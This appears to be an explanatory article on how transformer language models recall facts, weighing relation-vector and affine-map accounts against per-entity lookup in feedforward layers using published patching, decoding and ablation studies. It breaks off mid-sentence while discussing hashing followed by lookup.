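# Does a language model apply a general "capital of" rule or look up each answer? Relation vectors and per-entity storage in feedforward layers

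## What it means to add "capital of" or to look an answer up

In language model research, factual recall means completing a sentence with a fact that the sentence does not contain. After "The capital of Poland is", a large model gives "Warsaw" the highest probability. The prompt never mentions Warsaw, so the answer has to come from the model's parameters. Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Poland, capital of, Warsaw). A line of work that began around 2020 traces much of this ability to the model's feedforward layers, but researchers still dispute what those layers do. They may apply a general "capital of" operation that is the same for every country, or they may retrieve an answer that training stored for Poland alone. A third possibility is that the model first assembles several facts about Poland, including its language, currency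 and capital, and then uses a general mechanism to select the one that completes the prompt.

Which method a model uses matters for correcting a fact. Changing a general operation would affect the answers for every country, whereas a separately stored answer could be changed for one country alone.

### The parts of the model

Language models of the usual kind, called transformers, split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model keeps one vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and the feedforward layer, also known as the MLP or FFN, then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

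x_mid = x + Attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this form, which leaves out some normalisation steps. The running vector is called the residual stream, a term that researchers usually trace to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because the stream is a running sum, we can ask what a single layer contributed to it. The positions that matter most for facts are the last subject token, here "Poland", and the final token, here "is", from which the model predicts the answer.

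The feedforward layer itself is short enough to write out:

FFN(x) = V·σ(Kx) = σ(k₁·x)v₁ + σ(k₂·x)v₂ + …

Here σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each row k of the matrix K and the matching column v of V make up one neuron. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that the key k measures how well the input matches some pattern, and the layer adds the value v in proportion to the match. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students inspect the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as text ending in "substitutes" or text about television shows.

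The evidence on the values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed the key's strongest example in at most about 3.5% of neurons, though this is far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value. It is therefore too simple to say that one neuron holds "Warsaw".

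Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) object in *MemoryLLM* that the input to a middle layer already mixes everything the earlier layers added, which makes tracing a key back to a pattern in the text laborious and imprecise. Newer models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 also have a gate in the feedforward layer. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) explains that the gate makes the coefficient of each value a product of two matches instead of one, but the output is still a weighted sum of values. The importance of feedforward layers for recall also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking the early feedforward layers badly damaged recall in most GPT-type models, whereas the early attention layers were central in most Qwen models.

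The formula is compatible with both a general rule and per-country lookup. A key may match any prompt that asks for a capital, in which case the neuron adds the same value for every country, or it may match only Poland. Both cases count as "key-value memory", so the term alone is not evidence for lookup.

Most of the evidence comes from three techniques. The logit lens decodes an intermediate vector into words by applying the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into word scores. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues caution in *PatchLens* (2026) that it shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model goes on to use. Activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda define it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), overwrites a vector in one run with a vector saved from a run on another input. If a vector from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete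 "The Colosseum is in" with Paris, that vector carried the information that changed the answer. Ablation sets a component's output to zero or to its average and measures what the model loses.

### Three hypotheses

Let s stand for the vector of a subject in the residual stream, and o for a vector that decodes to the correct object.

The relation vector hypothesis is that the feedforward layer adds the same vector o_r whatever the subject:

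o ≈ s + o_r

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) describe a "content-independent update" in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, and they tested it by patching one such output into unrelated prompts. The idea goes back to the word vectors in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), where the vector from France to Paris is roughly equal to the one from Germany to Berlin.

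The affine hypothesis allows more. Each relation has a fixed matrix W_r as well as a fixed vector b_r:

o ≈ W_r·s + b_r

The matrix W_r can stretch, turn or discard parts of the subject's vector s before b_r is added. A matrix that keeps only the part of s concerning the capital, for example, would be a simple selector. If W_r leaves s unchanged, the formula reduces to adding a relation vector, so the relation vector is the stricter claim. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) estimates such maps for 47 relations and judges them by faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map gives the same top answer as the full model. Each map runs from the subject's vector at an intermediate layer to the last layer's vector at the final token. It therefore summarises many layers, including attention, and gives little evidence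 about any single feedforward layer.

Under per-entity lookup, the output depends on parameters θ_s that training has fitted to that one entity:

FFN(x) = h(x; θ_s)

Lookup is clearest when the subject vectors are at right angles to one another, as *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) assumes in its formal model. Each country can then have one neuron whose key is the country's own vector and whose value is its capital. When the input is Poland, every key except Poland's gives zero, so the layer adds Warsaw. A hundred countries need a hundred neurons, none of which helps with a new country. Pure storage of this general kind can work inside a transformer. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a feedforward layer built to hold a list of key-value pairs. The layer was frozen and placed in a one-layer transformer, and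 the rest of the model was then trained to use it.

Defining lookup loosely, as behaving like a table, excludes nothing, because every neuron is a table over any finite set of inputs, even in a model that generalises well, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out. Jaiswal and colleagues built feedforward layers that receive only the identity of the current token, so that a literal table can replace them. Even in those layers, tokens with similar meanings, such as personal names or places, tended to activate similar keys. The Google DeepMind team offers a better test: a task is pure memorisation if examples already seen don't help with a new entity beyond giving the base rates of the answers. For example, beyond those base rates, knowing one basketball player's team doesn't help predict another's. Many real tasks fall between pure memorisation and generalisation, and Google DeepMind's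 team calls these memorisation with rules of thumb. English plurals are an example, since adding "s" works for most nouns but not for "child".

### Shared and specific parts

The hypotheses are less exclusive than they look, because any set of outputs splits exactly into a shared and a specific part. Take the feedforward output for each of n countries, call the average m, and call what remains for each country d_s. Then

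FFN(x_s) = m + d_s

and the d_s sum to zero. This is arithmetic and holds for every model. A pure relation vector is the case where every d_s is zero. In pure lookup the d_s do all the choosing between answers. What needs measuring is the proportion, and a mixture would be no surprise: Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that factual recall adds up several independent mechanisms that reinforce one another on the correct attribute.

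A small example shows what the shared part can and cannot do. Three countries and their capitals are points on a plane, and the model answers with the word nearest its final vector. The example compares an orderly arrangement, where each capital lies directly above its country, with a scrambled one, where the capitals are elsewhere.

| Country | Capital, orderly | Capital, scrambled | Step needed when scrambled | Country + (0,3) when scrambled |
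|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (1,0) | Paris (1,3) | Paris (4,3) | (3,3) | Warsaw |
| Poland (2,0) | Warsaw (2,3) | Warsaw (1,3) | (−1,3) | Beijing |
| China (4,0) | Beijing (4,3) | Beijing (2,3) | (−2,3) | Paris |

In the orderly arrangement, the offset (0,3) takes every country to its capital. In the scrambled one, the average step is still (0,3), but adding it gives every country the wrong capital. The offset (−2,3) gets Poland and China right, but no single offset works for all three countries, because France has to move right and Poland left. An affine map also fails, because the countries lie on a line and the map has to keep their order or reverse it, while the scrambled capitals do neither. If the capitals had been a mirror image, with Paris at 4, Warsaw at 3 and Beijing at 1, a matrix that flips the first coordinate would have worked where no offset could. For the scrambled arrangement,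 the remaining option is to store a correction for each country, namely (3,0) for France, (−1,0) for Poland and (−2,0) for China.

The shared part moves each country to a capital, and the correction determines which one. With only the corrections, France ends at (4,0), which is China, and Poland ends at France. The shared part alone takes every country to the wrong capital, even though it makes up about 66% of the average output by squared length in the scrambled arrangement. A large shared component in a real model is therefore weak evidence that a rule produces the right answer.

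If word scores are a linear function of the vector, a fixed offset raises Warsaw's score relative to Beijing's by the same amount for Poland as for China. The offset can favour cities over countries, but it cannot favour Warsaw for Poland and Beijing for China. That preference must already be in the subject's vector or come from the specific part. Later layers are not linear and could change this, but then those layers would be choosing the capital. The offset therefore works only if the arrangement of the vectors already stores the fact. In the orderly arrangement, somebody had to place Poland below Warsaw, as some stage of training must do in a real model.

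In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) consider N subjects with R relations each. If the subject vectors are short, their key-value design needs a feedforward layer whose width grows with N·R. If each subject's vector instead holds its R answers, a width of about R·log N is enough, because the layer only has to select one of them. This moves the facts from the feedforward weights into the subject vectors, and they note that the total number of parameters stays similar.

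Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, produced something close to this division in a small trained model. They taught it invented country-capital pairs, all in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed such statements almost perfectly, but never gave the capital after the list form "- Capital of X:". Adding one fixed direction to the vector just before the answer raised accuracy on the list form from 0% to 92%, and a direction derived from birth years raised it to 91%. The model needed the added direction to answer in the list form, but that direction can hardly have contained the capitals, which the model had to learn pair by pair.

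### What each hypothesis predicts

Four kinds of test separate the hypotheses, some better than others. A new subject is a real country not used to derive the vector or map. A rare subject is one that seldom appears in the training text, and an invented subject has no correct answer.

| Test | Relation vector | Affine map | Per-entity lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subject | A vector taken from Poland's run turns China into Beijing | A map estimated on a few countries gives the model's answers for the others | Nothing transfers beyond base rates |
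| Rare subject | Works only if the subject's vector already lies in the right place | Works only if the subject's vector already holds the attribute | Works only if training stored that fact |
| Invented subject | Some city, set by where the name's vector happens to lie | Some city, often that of a similar-looking name | No key matches well, so a common or generic answer |
| Removed neuron | One relation suffers, for all subjects | One relation suffers if the neuron belongs to the map | One or a few entities suffer, and the others survive |

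Trying a new subject is the clearest test, and patching lets us see how a transfer fails. In the scrambled arrangement, adding France's output (3,3) to Poland gives (5,3), which is nearest to Paris. The vector has transferred France's own answer, as we would expect from lookup, and this could not happen if it were a relation vector.

Counting errors on rare subjects does little to distinguish the three hypotheses, because they all predict more errors on such subjects. The kind of error is more informative. A model that applies a relation vector to a badly placed subject should still produce a city, while a model with a missing entry gives whatever answer is common for that sort of question.

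The effect of removing a neuron is harder to interpret than the table suggests. If the model spreads each stored fact over hundreds of neurons, as the counts of active neurons in Geva and colleagues' model would allow, removing one may change no answers, or may damage answers about various unrelated entities. The affine hypothesis is also compatible with both patterns of loss. Removing a neuron that helps to fill in Poland's vector could make the model lose Poland's language and currency but leave the capitals of other countries intact.

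## The case for a general rule that turns countries into capitals

Merullo and colleagues, who studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, first claimed that feedforward layers add a general "capital of" vector. In slides for a later talk, Pavlick (2024) described two ways a model could arrive at "Warsaw". It might rely on word association, so that "Warsaw" becomes likely because it often occurs near "Poland", "capital" and "of". Or it might infer the function the prompt calls for from an example, such as France and Paris, and apply it to Poland. Unlike an association, which is tied to particular words, a function should still work when researchers move it from one prompt to another, as they try to do in the main experiment.

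### The step from country to capital

In the capitals task, Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model from 2019, prompts containing one question and answer about France, followed by the same question about Poland. They used the logit lens to decode the residual stream at the final token after every layer. In the later layers, "Poland" became the top word. At layer 19, "Warsaw" replaced it and stayed on top until the end. They called these stages argument formation, function application and saturation, by analogy with a program that first finds its input x and then computes get_capital(x).

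Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, repeated the decoding but not the subsequent patching. They used 15 well-known countries and 15 phrasings, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", without a worked example. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the country stood out after layer 9. In layer 10, the country was still ahead of the capital after attention added its output, but the capital overtook it after the feedforward layer added its own. This is fairly direct evidence that a feedforward layer completes the step from country to capital.

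Other details depend on the prompt and the measure. Lv and colleagues placed the crossing in GPT-2 Medium at layer 15, four layers earlier than in the Poland example. They also found that saturation appears only in the capital's rank, because its probability drops sharply in the last two layers of GPT-2 small, though its rank may stay the same.

### Moving the vector to another country

Decoding shows that the step happens, but not that it is the same step for every country. To test this, Merullo and colleagues saved the output of the layer-19 feedforward layer from the Poland run. Call this vector o_city. They then gave the model nonsense prompts, strings of unrelated words in which "China" keeps recurring, so that the natural continuation is simply another "China". While the model processed such a prompt, they overwrote the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23, the last six, with o_city.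 The stream at the end is then

x_final = x_18 + A + 6·o_city

where x_18 is the stream entering layer 18 and A is everything that attention adds in the last six layers. The model now answered "Beijing".

Across countries, the correct capital rose from about 10th place to about 3rd, and it became the top word in 21.3% of cases. In the same procedure, a vector for uppercasing, which turns "brown" into "Brown", put the right word first in 53.5% of cases, and a vector for the past tense did so in 7.8%. Adding the capitals vector to questions without a worked example raised accuracy from 5.6% to 33.0%.

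The nonsense prompts make this a strong argument because they contain neither "capital" nor a question, so only the vector can have led the model to name a capital. The vector came from Poland, so a stored answer should have produced "Warsaw", as France's step produced Paris in the scrambled example. If the layer retrieved only a fact about Poland, it would be unclear why its output helps the model to name Beijing.

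In its strongest form, the general rule also takes little storage. One vector works for about two hundred countries, and a new country needs no new feedforward neurons as long as its vector is in the right position relative to its capital's vector.

Independent evidence suggests that the difference between a capital's vector and its country's vector is roughly the same across countries. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, took vectors from Llama-2-7B for phrases like "She travelled to Athens" and checked whether Athens − Greece + China was nearest to Beijing. With raw vectors from the residual stream, the arithmetic was right 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first transformed the vectors with the weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of words rather than their spelling. This matched the model's own accuracy when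 it was given five worked examples. Reducing the transformation to 256 of its 4,096 dimensions did not lower accuracy.

The parallelogram therefore exists in part of the residual stream, but other information hides it. The nearest neighbour was chosen only from the words in the task, which is an easier test than searching the whole vocabulary, and the vectors came from the residual stream rather than from feedforward outputs. On their project page, Feucht and colleagues speculate that Athens − Greece and the vector from GPT-2 Medium "may be the very same vectors", but they did not compare the two.

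Theory shows how a model could come to use such an arrangement. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, again extracted the task vector from GPT-2 Medium, as an illustration, and built a mathematical model of what they saw. Every word belonging to a task has a component a, common to the task, and an individual component b:

question word ≈ 0.1·a ± b
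answer word ≈ a ± b

Adding *a* to the question word therefore gives approximately the answer. Bu and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer, trained by gradient descent on question-and-answer sentences, learns to produce *a* and add it. When they trained it on bare word pairs instead, it also memorised the individual components, and in their simulations its error rate stayed at about 0.2. The proof assumes that a country and its capital share the same *b*, so it explains how a model learns to produce and add *a*, but not how Poland and Warsaw came to share a component. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some single-token recall tasks.

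### What was there before the vector

In the patching experiment, Beijing, the correct capital, already ranked about 10th among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens before the vector was patched in, although the prompt contained no request. Most of the selection had therefore already happened. The vector moved Beijing past a handful of higher-ranked tokens, including "China".

Lv and colleagues found a likely source of the capital in GPT-2 small. One attention head in layer 9 reads from the country token and writes to the final token, and correct capitals appear among the top five words that its output decodes to. Some capitals appear even when the head receives only the country's initial embedding. At the input to the layer-10 feedforward layer, the residual stream is almost as similar to the capital's output vector as to the country's, with cosine similarities (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right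 angle) of 0.197 and 0.213. The feedforward output is nearly at right angles to both the country's vector (0.048) and the capital's (0.034), and decoding it alone gives neither word. It changes the answer by shifting the stream's direction, which fits the idea of a relation vector better than that of a stored "Beijing".

To find out how much of the tilt is the same for every country, Lv and colleagues fitted the layer's output as a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs:

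FFN(x) ≈ b + w_0·x_in + w_1·a_1 + … + w_12·a_12

(b here is a new vector, unrelated to the b of the theory above.) The vector x_in is the stream entering the layer, a_1 to a_12 are the outputs of its attention heads, and each w is a single number. Both b and the weights are fixed across countries. When they substituted fits of this kind for the real feedforward outputs, the average final score of the capital was almost unchanged, at 13.08 and 13.15 in the two versions. They then looked at b within the plane that contains the country's and the capital's output vectors, and compared it with the direction from country to capital. The similarity was 0.946, against only 0.361 for the layer's whole output. Other models gave somewhat lower values:

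| Model | Layer | Similarity of b to the direction from country to capital |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 0.946 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15 | 0.661 |
| GPT-2 large | 27 | 0.821 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | 0.882 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22 | 0.772 |
| OPT-1.3B (one prompt, England) | 20 | 0.1 |

This is probably the best measurement in favour of a shared component, since b is constant by construction. But it compares each country only with its own capital, so a vector pointing from countries in general towards cities in general would also score well. The results support a common step from countries to cities, though the choice of the right city still depends on which city the residual stream already favours.

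OPT-1.3B is an exception even to the common step. On a prompt about England, the constant part of the layer pointed from "England" towards the word "not", with a similarity of 0.778, and hardly at all towards "London". Lv and colleagues warn that researchers have to work out the role of each feedforward layer case by case.

The gain on questions without a worked example is similarly ambiguous. GPT-2 small tends to continue "The capital of X is" with a word such as "not", and if GPT-2 Medium does the same, its 5.6% reflects a failure to predict the right kind of word as well as a failure to recall capitals. A vector that only made city names more likely would then help a great deal. The birth-year direction of Jang, Kim and Lee also helped the model produce capitals, so an improvement in accuracy is not good evidence of what a vector represents. Countries whose best-known city is not the capital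 would make a sharper test. For Australia, a "capital of" vector should produce Canberra, while a "city in" vector would more likely produce Sydney.

### Where the vector fails

In Merullo and colleagues' patching experiment, the vector had no effect for about 37% of countries. A rule that the model applied in the same way to every country should not fail for so many, unless the vectors representing those countries lie too far from where the rule works. Some of the errors support this explanation. For Armenia, the patched model answered "Vienna", the capital of a different country. Adding a relation vector to a badly placed subject vector should produce this kind of error, so the mistake is evidence for a shared step, but it also suggests that the step alone is not enough to get the fact right.

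Patching a single layer was also not enough, so the main experiment overwrites six. In the Poland run, layer 19 wrote o_city once, whereas the patched run contains it six times. The patch also deletes whatever those six layers would otherwise have written, some of which may have been keeping "China" in first place. The rise from 10th to 3rd place may therefore depend on both the extra copies of the vector and the deletion. A run with the same six outputs set to zero would show how much of the rise comes from the deletion alone.

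Words that the model splits into several tokens did worse than single-token words. This would be expected if the mechanism is an offset between two points. At the final token, the model predicts only the first piece of the capital's name. Many unrelated words may share that piece, so its output vector need not lie near the point the offset gives. Many less familiar countries and capitals have names that are split this way, so the headline figures describe the mechanism best for the better-known ones.

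The effect also varied by model, and the capitals vector worked only weakly in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. GPT-J does respond strongly to another kind of shared vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) averages the outputs of selected attention heads over many prompts for one task and adds the result to the stream. With the country-capital vector added, GPT-J completed "A couple years ago I visited Belarus, and I was in" with "Minsk", and it also gave the right capitals for Italy and Mongolia. These are sample completions, but they show that a single vector can make GPT-J produce the capitals of different countries.

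A model need not get from country to capital by arithmetic. If researchers add a vector partway through the network, the layers above it can still look up the answer, and in that case the vector works as a request for a capital. The offset in GPT-2 Medium acts in the last six layers, which leaves fewer layers for a lookup. For GPT-J, the evidence is stronger for a request shared across countries than for a feedforward layer that adds the step from country to capital.

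### Removing feedforward layers

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether models need their feedforward layers for this kind of task. They used a puzzle in which the prompt lists coloured objects and then asks for the colour of one of them. In one version, the prompt gives the colour as "silver" and the expected answer is "Silver", so the model has to produce a form that isn't in the prompt. In the other, the prompt contains the colour in the right form, so the model can copy it. When they ablated feedforward layers in BLOOM, the largest model in the study, performance fell by 73% on the first version and by 17% on the second.

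They concluded that feedforward layers matter for retrieving something from memory and much less for copying from the prompt, where attention can do most of the copying. The contrast is a useful control, because general damage to the model should have hurt both versions of the task about equally. But it cannot show whether the layers contain a rule or a table. Suppose BLOOM kept a separate entry for each colour, with one neuron turning "silver" into "Silver" and another turning "brown" into "Brown". Ablating the layers would remove all the entries, and the results would look the same as if it had removed a general rule. To tell the two apart by ablation, one would have to remove less and see whether the damage spreads over a relation or stays with particular entities, as the section on switching neurons off discusses. The results also concern capital letters, not capital cities, so they apply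 to Poland and Warsaw only by analogy.

### Relations without the pattern

In the three original tasks, each country has its own capital, each lower-case word its own upper-case form, and each verb, with few exceptions, its own past tense. Merullo and colleagues therefore added six tasks, three that also pair each input with a separate answer and three that do not. The latter three showed no switch from argument to answer. The clearest case is giving a person's nationality from their name. The model answered 73% of these questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the missing pattern.

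Their explanation is that an offset suits one-to-one relations, since adding the same vector to the representations of two different people cannot give the same result. But being one-to-one is not sufficient, because the results for noun plurals were mostly negative even though plurals are nearly as regular as uppercasing. Feucht and colleagues could turn singular nouns into plurals by vector arithmetic in Llama-2-7B, so at least one model represents these words in a way that lets an offset work. GPT-2 Medium may do so too, in which case its feedforward layers don't use an available offset, or the two models may differ.

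The nationality result limits the claim more than any of the errors on capitals do. The model answers 73% of nationality questions without the pattern, so it has another way of recalling facts. Many everyday facts, such as a person's profession or the country a landmark is in, also have answers that many subjects share. If a second mechanism handles those, it could also handle capitals, and reinforce or correct the offset's output.

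### Newer models

No direct replication of the patching experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. Researchers found the offset in the feedforward outputs of models that are now old and mostly small. The later work that builds on this result either proves theorems about simplified transformers or tests vectors from other parts of the network.

In *MicroLens*, which has the nearest evidence from a recent model, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) edited the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model released in 2025. They gave it country-capital prompts with five worked examples and replaced the vector at the country's token with one from a prompt about another country. When they replaced Russia's vector with Japan's, the model output "Tokyo" if they made the change at layer 21 or earlier, and "Moscow" if they made it later. Over the whole set, such replacements produced the new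 country's capital up to 99% of the time. The country is evidently an exchangeable input to the rest of the network, as it would be to a general function. However, a lookup table would produce the same results, since Japan's vector would match Japan's entry.

A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model applies a function at the final token. Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. By layer 25, "Texas" was the top word at the final token, and "Austin" followed it, much as "Warsaw" follows "Poland" in GPT-2 Medium. If a later layer were computing get_capital("Texas") at that position, replacing the Texas component with the California one should produce "Sacramento", but the model produced "California". Across all the American questions, this edit gave the new state's capital at most 8% of the time, and on questions about other countries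 it succeeded at most 22% of the time. The same edit at the city's token succeeded 92% and 98% of the time, respectively.

The decoded words in Gemma thus went from argument to answer, but the model did not use the visible argument to find the answer. This does not refute the result in GPT-2 Medium, which is also supported by a patch. The questions in Gemma also involve two steps, and the edit changes only one direction in the stream, which may not be the one that later layers read at the final token. Still, a switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" in the decoded words of a newer model would be weak evidence for the rule until somebody patches that model's own feedforward output into a prompt about another country.

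## The case for lookup, with each entity stored separately

GPT-2 Medium must have some way to recall nationalities without an offset, and a lookup table is the obvious candidate. The name "Tim Duncan" doesn't imply basketball, just as "Poland" doesn't imply "Warsaw". *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) compares recalling such facts to a student's memorising. Tim Duncan's playing basketball has little to do with George Brett's playing baseball, so the model has to learn to store the two facts separately.

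An entity's name sometimes hints at the answer. The capital of Mexico is Mexico City, and the cultural origin of a person's name suggests which sports they are likely to play. But these hints leave most of the answers open, so a model that gets those right must have stored them somewhere.

### Counting the bits

A counting argument makes this more precise. Suppose 4,096 subjects each have a different answer out of 4,096, assigned at random. There are 4096! possible assignments, and the number of bits needed to specify one of them is

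log₂(4096!) ≈ 4096 · log₂(4096/e) ≈ 43,000

or between 10 and 11 bits per subject. A vector of 128 numbers at 16 bits each holds only 128 · 16 = 2,048 bits. It can distinguish at most 2^2,048 of the roughly 2^43,000 assignments, so no procedure could recover all the answers from that one vector. These sizes are realistic for a small model. In experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional vectors memorised 16 random assignments over 4,096 subjects, which comes to about 690,000 bits.

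The counting argument shows that storage for arbitrary facts has to grow with the number of entities, in the subject vectors or in the later weights. This rules out a relation vector that contains the answers, but the relation vector hypothesis doesn't require one. The facts may lie in the positions of the subject vectors, as they do in the orderly arrangement of countries and capitals. The 4,096 subject vectors can together hold more than eight million bits. The argument doesn't rule out an affine map either, since a 128-by-128 matrix at the same precision holds about 262,000 bits.

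Ravfogel and colleagues froze the subject vectors at random values and trained the rest of the model. The model still memorised every fact, but it needed wider vectors, with at least 512 dimensions instead of 128 for 16 relations. Training can therefore store the facts in the other weights when the subject vectors contain no information about them.

Feedforward layers can also store a table efficiently. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), from Hazy Research at Stanford, describes layers built to hold F arbitrary facts in a number of parameters proportional to F·log F. For the idealised inputs used in earlier theory, this growth rate matches the lower bound from a counting argument. The group's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives a direct formula for building such layers and a theoretical explanation for the earlier observation that language models can store facts at the optimal rate.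 If a table is already close to the limit, a general rule would save few parameters on truly arbitrary facts.

### Five layers that recall an athlete's sport

"Poland" is a single token, so facts about it could be stored in that token's own vector. This mostly doesn't work for people's names. Many people are called "Michael" and many are called "Jordan", so neither token's vector is a good place to store one person's sport. The model has to combine the two tokens to identify the person. This is partly why Nanda and colleagues studied athletes. They used Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model and the smallest they found that could do the task well for many athletes.

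Each prompt gave one example, about Tiger Woods and golf, and then continued "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The possible answers were baseball, basketball and American football. Google DeepMind's team began with several thousand athletes and kept the 1,500 for whom Pythia gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This filter introduces some bias. If the model picked randomly among the three sports for a thousand athletes whose sport it hadn't learned, about 333 answers would be correct and would look like knowledge. The team set the threshold at 50% to reduce the number of such cases.

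They then simplified the model one part at a time and checked how often it still gave the right sport:

| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100%, because of the filter |
| Everything up to layer 16, then a linear readout of the sport | 98% |
| The name alone, attention only in layers 0 and 1, feedforward layers up to 15 | 94% |
| The same, with feedforward layers only up to 6 | 85% |

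The readout comes from the weights of one attention head in layer 16. This head attends from the final token to the last token of the name and copies the sport from there. Combining its weights with the output vectors for the three sports gives a score for each sport, without any fitting to the athletes. In the lower layers, the team replaced attention's output from layer 2 onwards with its average, which did little harm. Attention in layers 0 and 1 was necessary because it brings the first name to the position of the surname.

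For names of exactly two tokens, the team simplified the model further by replacing the input to layer 2 with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. Feedforward layers 2 to 6 then processed that sum. This reduced model recalls the sport with 86% accuracy on the filtered set, which narrowed the recall of the sport to five feedforward layers with about 50,000 neurons.

The text before the name mattered little. The layers make the sport available at "Jordan" even when the input is just a start marker followed by "Michael Jordan", so they cannot be responding to a request for the sport, as a "plays the sport of" vector would. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) also describes this stage as a lookup that depends largely on the subject's name rather than on the preceding context.

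### Why a two-token name needs a logical AND

At the input to layer 2, a two-token name is the sum of two vectors. Any score that is linear in this sum obeys

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

because both sides add up the same four token vectors. Suppose a model recognises basketball players by a score above some threshold. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both pass, then Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan must pass as well, although Pythia knows neither of them as an athlete. Adding a relation vector changes nothing here, since it adds the same amount to both sides, and an affine map also preserves the equation. Neither of the two general hypotheses can therefore complete this step alone. They could still apply later, once something non-linear has worked out who the person is.

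The missing operation is a logical AND, which is true only if the first name is Michael and the surname is Jordan. A single neuron can compute it:

output = max(0, michael + jordan − 1)

where "michael" and "jordan" are each 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 for Michael Jordan, but 0 for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan. One such neuron per person would be easy to understand but wasteful. A neuron can cover two people by testing for "Michael or Tim" and "Jordan or Duncan", but it will then also respond to Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If every athlete activates a different set of shared neurons, these errors may largely cancel out.

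### One step for each name

Google DeepMind's team first tested whether the five layers use the simplest form of this scheme, which they call single-step detokenization. Each neuron would read the name tokens directly, compute an AND of them for each of its athletes, and add all the facts the model has stored about that athlete. The layers would then work in parallel, and a single layer could in principle replace all five.

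The layers depend on one another. For each pair of layers, the team replaced what the earlier one passes to the later one with its average, while leaving the earlier layer's path to the readout intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they replaced what layer 2 passes on. This drop could have a trivial cause. If layer 2 always doubled the surname's vector, for example, the later layers would be tuned to a doubled vector, and replacing layer 2's output with its average would hurt performance even though layer 2 had computed nothing about the athlete.

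A second test used nine facts about Michael Jordan for which Pythia gave the right answer, including his sport, his team, his college's state, his draft year, his shirt number and his part in *Space Jam*. If a neuron adds all of Jordan's facts once it detects his name, the same neurons should matter for every fact. The team switched off each neuron in the five layers in turn and recorded how the probability of each answer changed. For almost every pair of facts, the correlation between the two sets of changes was very low. The only moderate correlation was between his draft year and the year of his Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

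Pythia therefore doesn't seem to store all its facts about Jordan in one record. If this is lookup, the stored unit is closer to a single fact than to an entity. We would also expect low correlations if some neurons were responsible for an attribute shared by many players, such as playing for a team in Chicago. The test covers only one athlete, and switching off single neurons can give misleading results because others may compensate.

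The most elaborate test asked where the AND is computed. Let E(first, last) be a neuron's average activation for names of a given kind. The team's measure of non-linearity is

E(Michael, Jordan) − E(other, Jordan) − E(Michael, other) + E(other, other)

This quantity is zero if the two tokens contribute separate amounts. For a perfect AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for an OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. To estimate the averages, the team combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames. They then measured how much of the quantity arises inside the neurons that write directly to the sport readout, rather than reaching them from earlier layers.

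Under the one-step hypothesis, the share should be close to 100%, but the median was about 23%. Most of the AND was already present in these neurons' inputs. The team considers this strong evidence against the hypothesis, but warns that the measure takes differences of differences of differences and involved many subjective choices. None of the alternatives they tried brought the share close to 100%.

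### Hashing followed by lookup

The team's second hypothesis proposes a purpose for the intermediate vectors if later layers use ANDs from earlier ones. The first few layers would act like a hash function, which in computing turns similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. The vectors for Michael Jordan and Michael Smith would end up nearly at right angles despite the shared first name. The later layers would then map each hashed vector to a sport.

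Right angles make lookup easy, and they also let one neuron serve many people. Write h for the hashed vectors and assume that each has length 1. A "baseball neuron" could have the key

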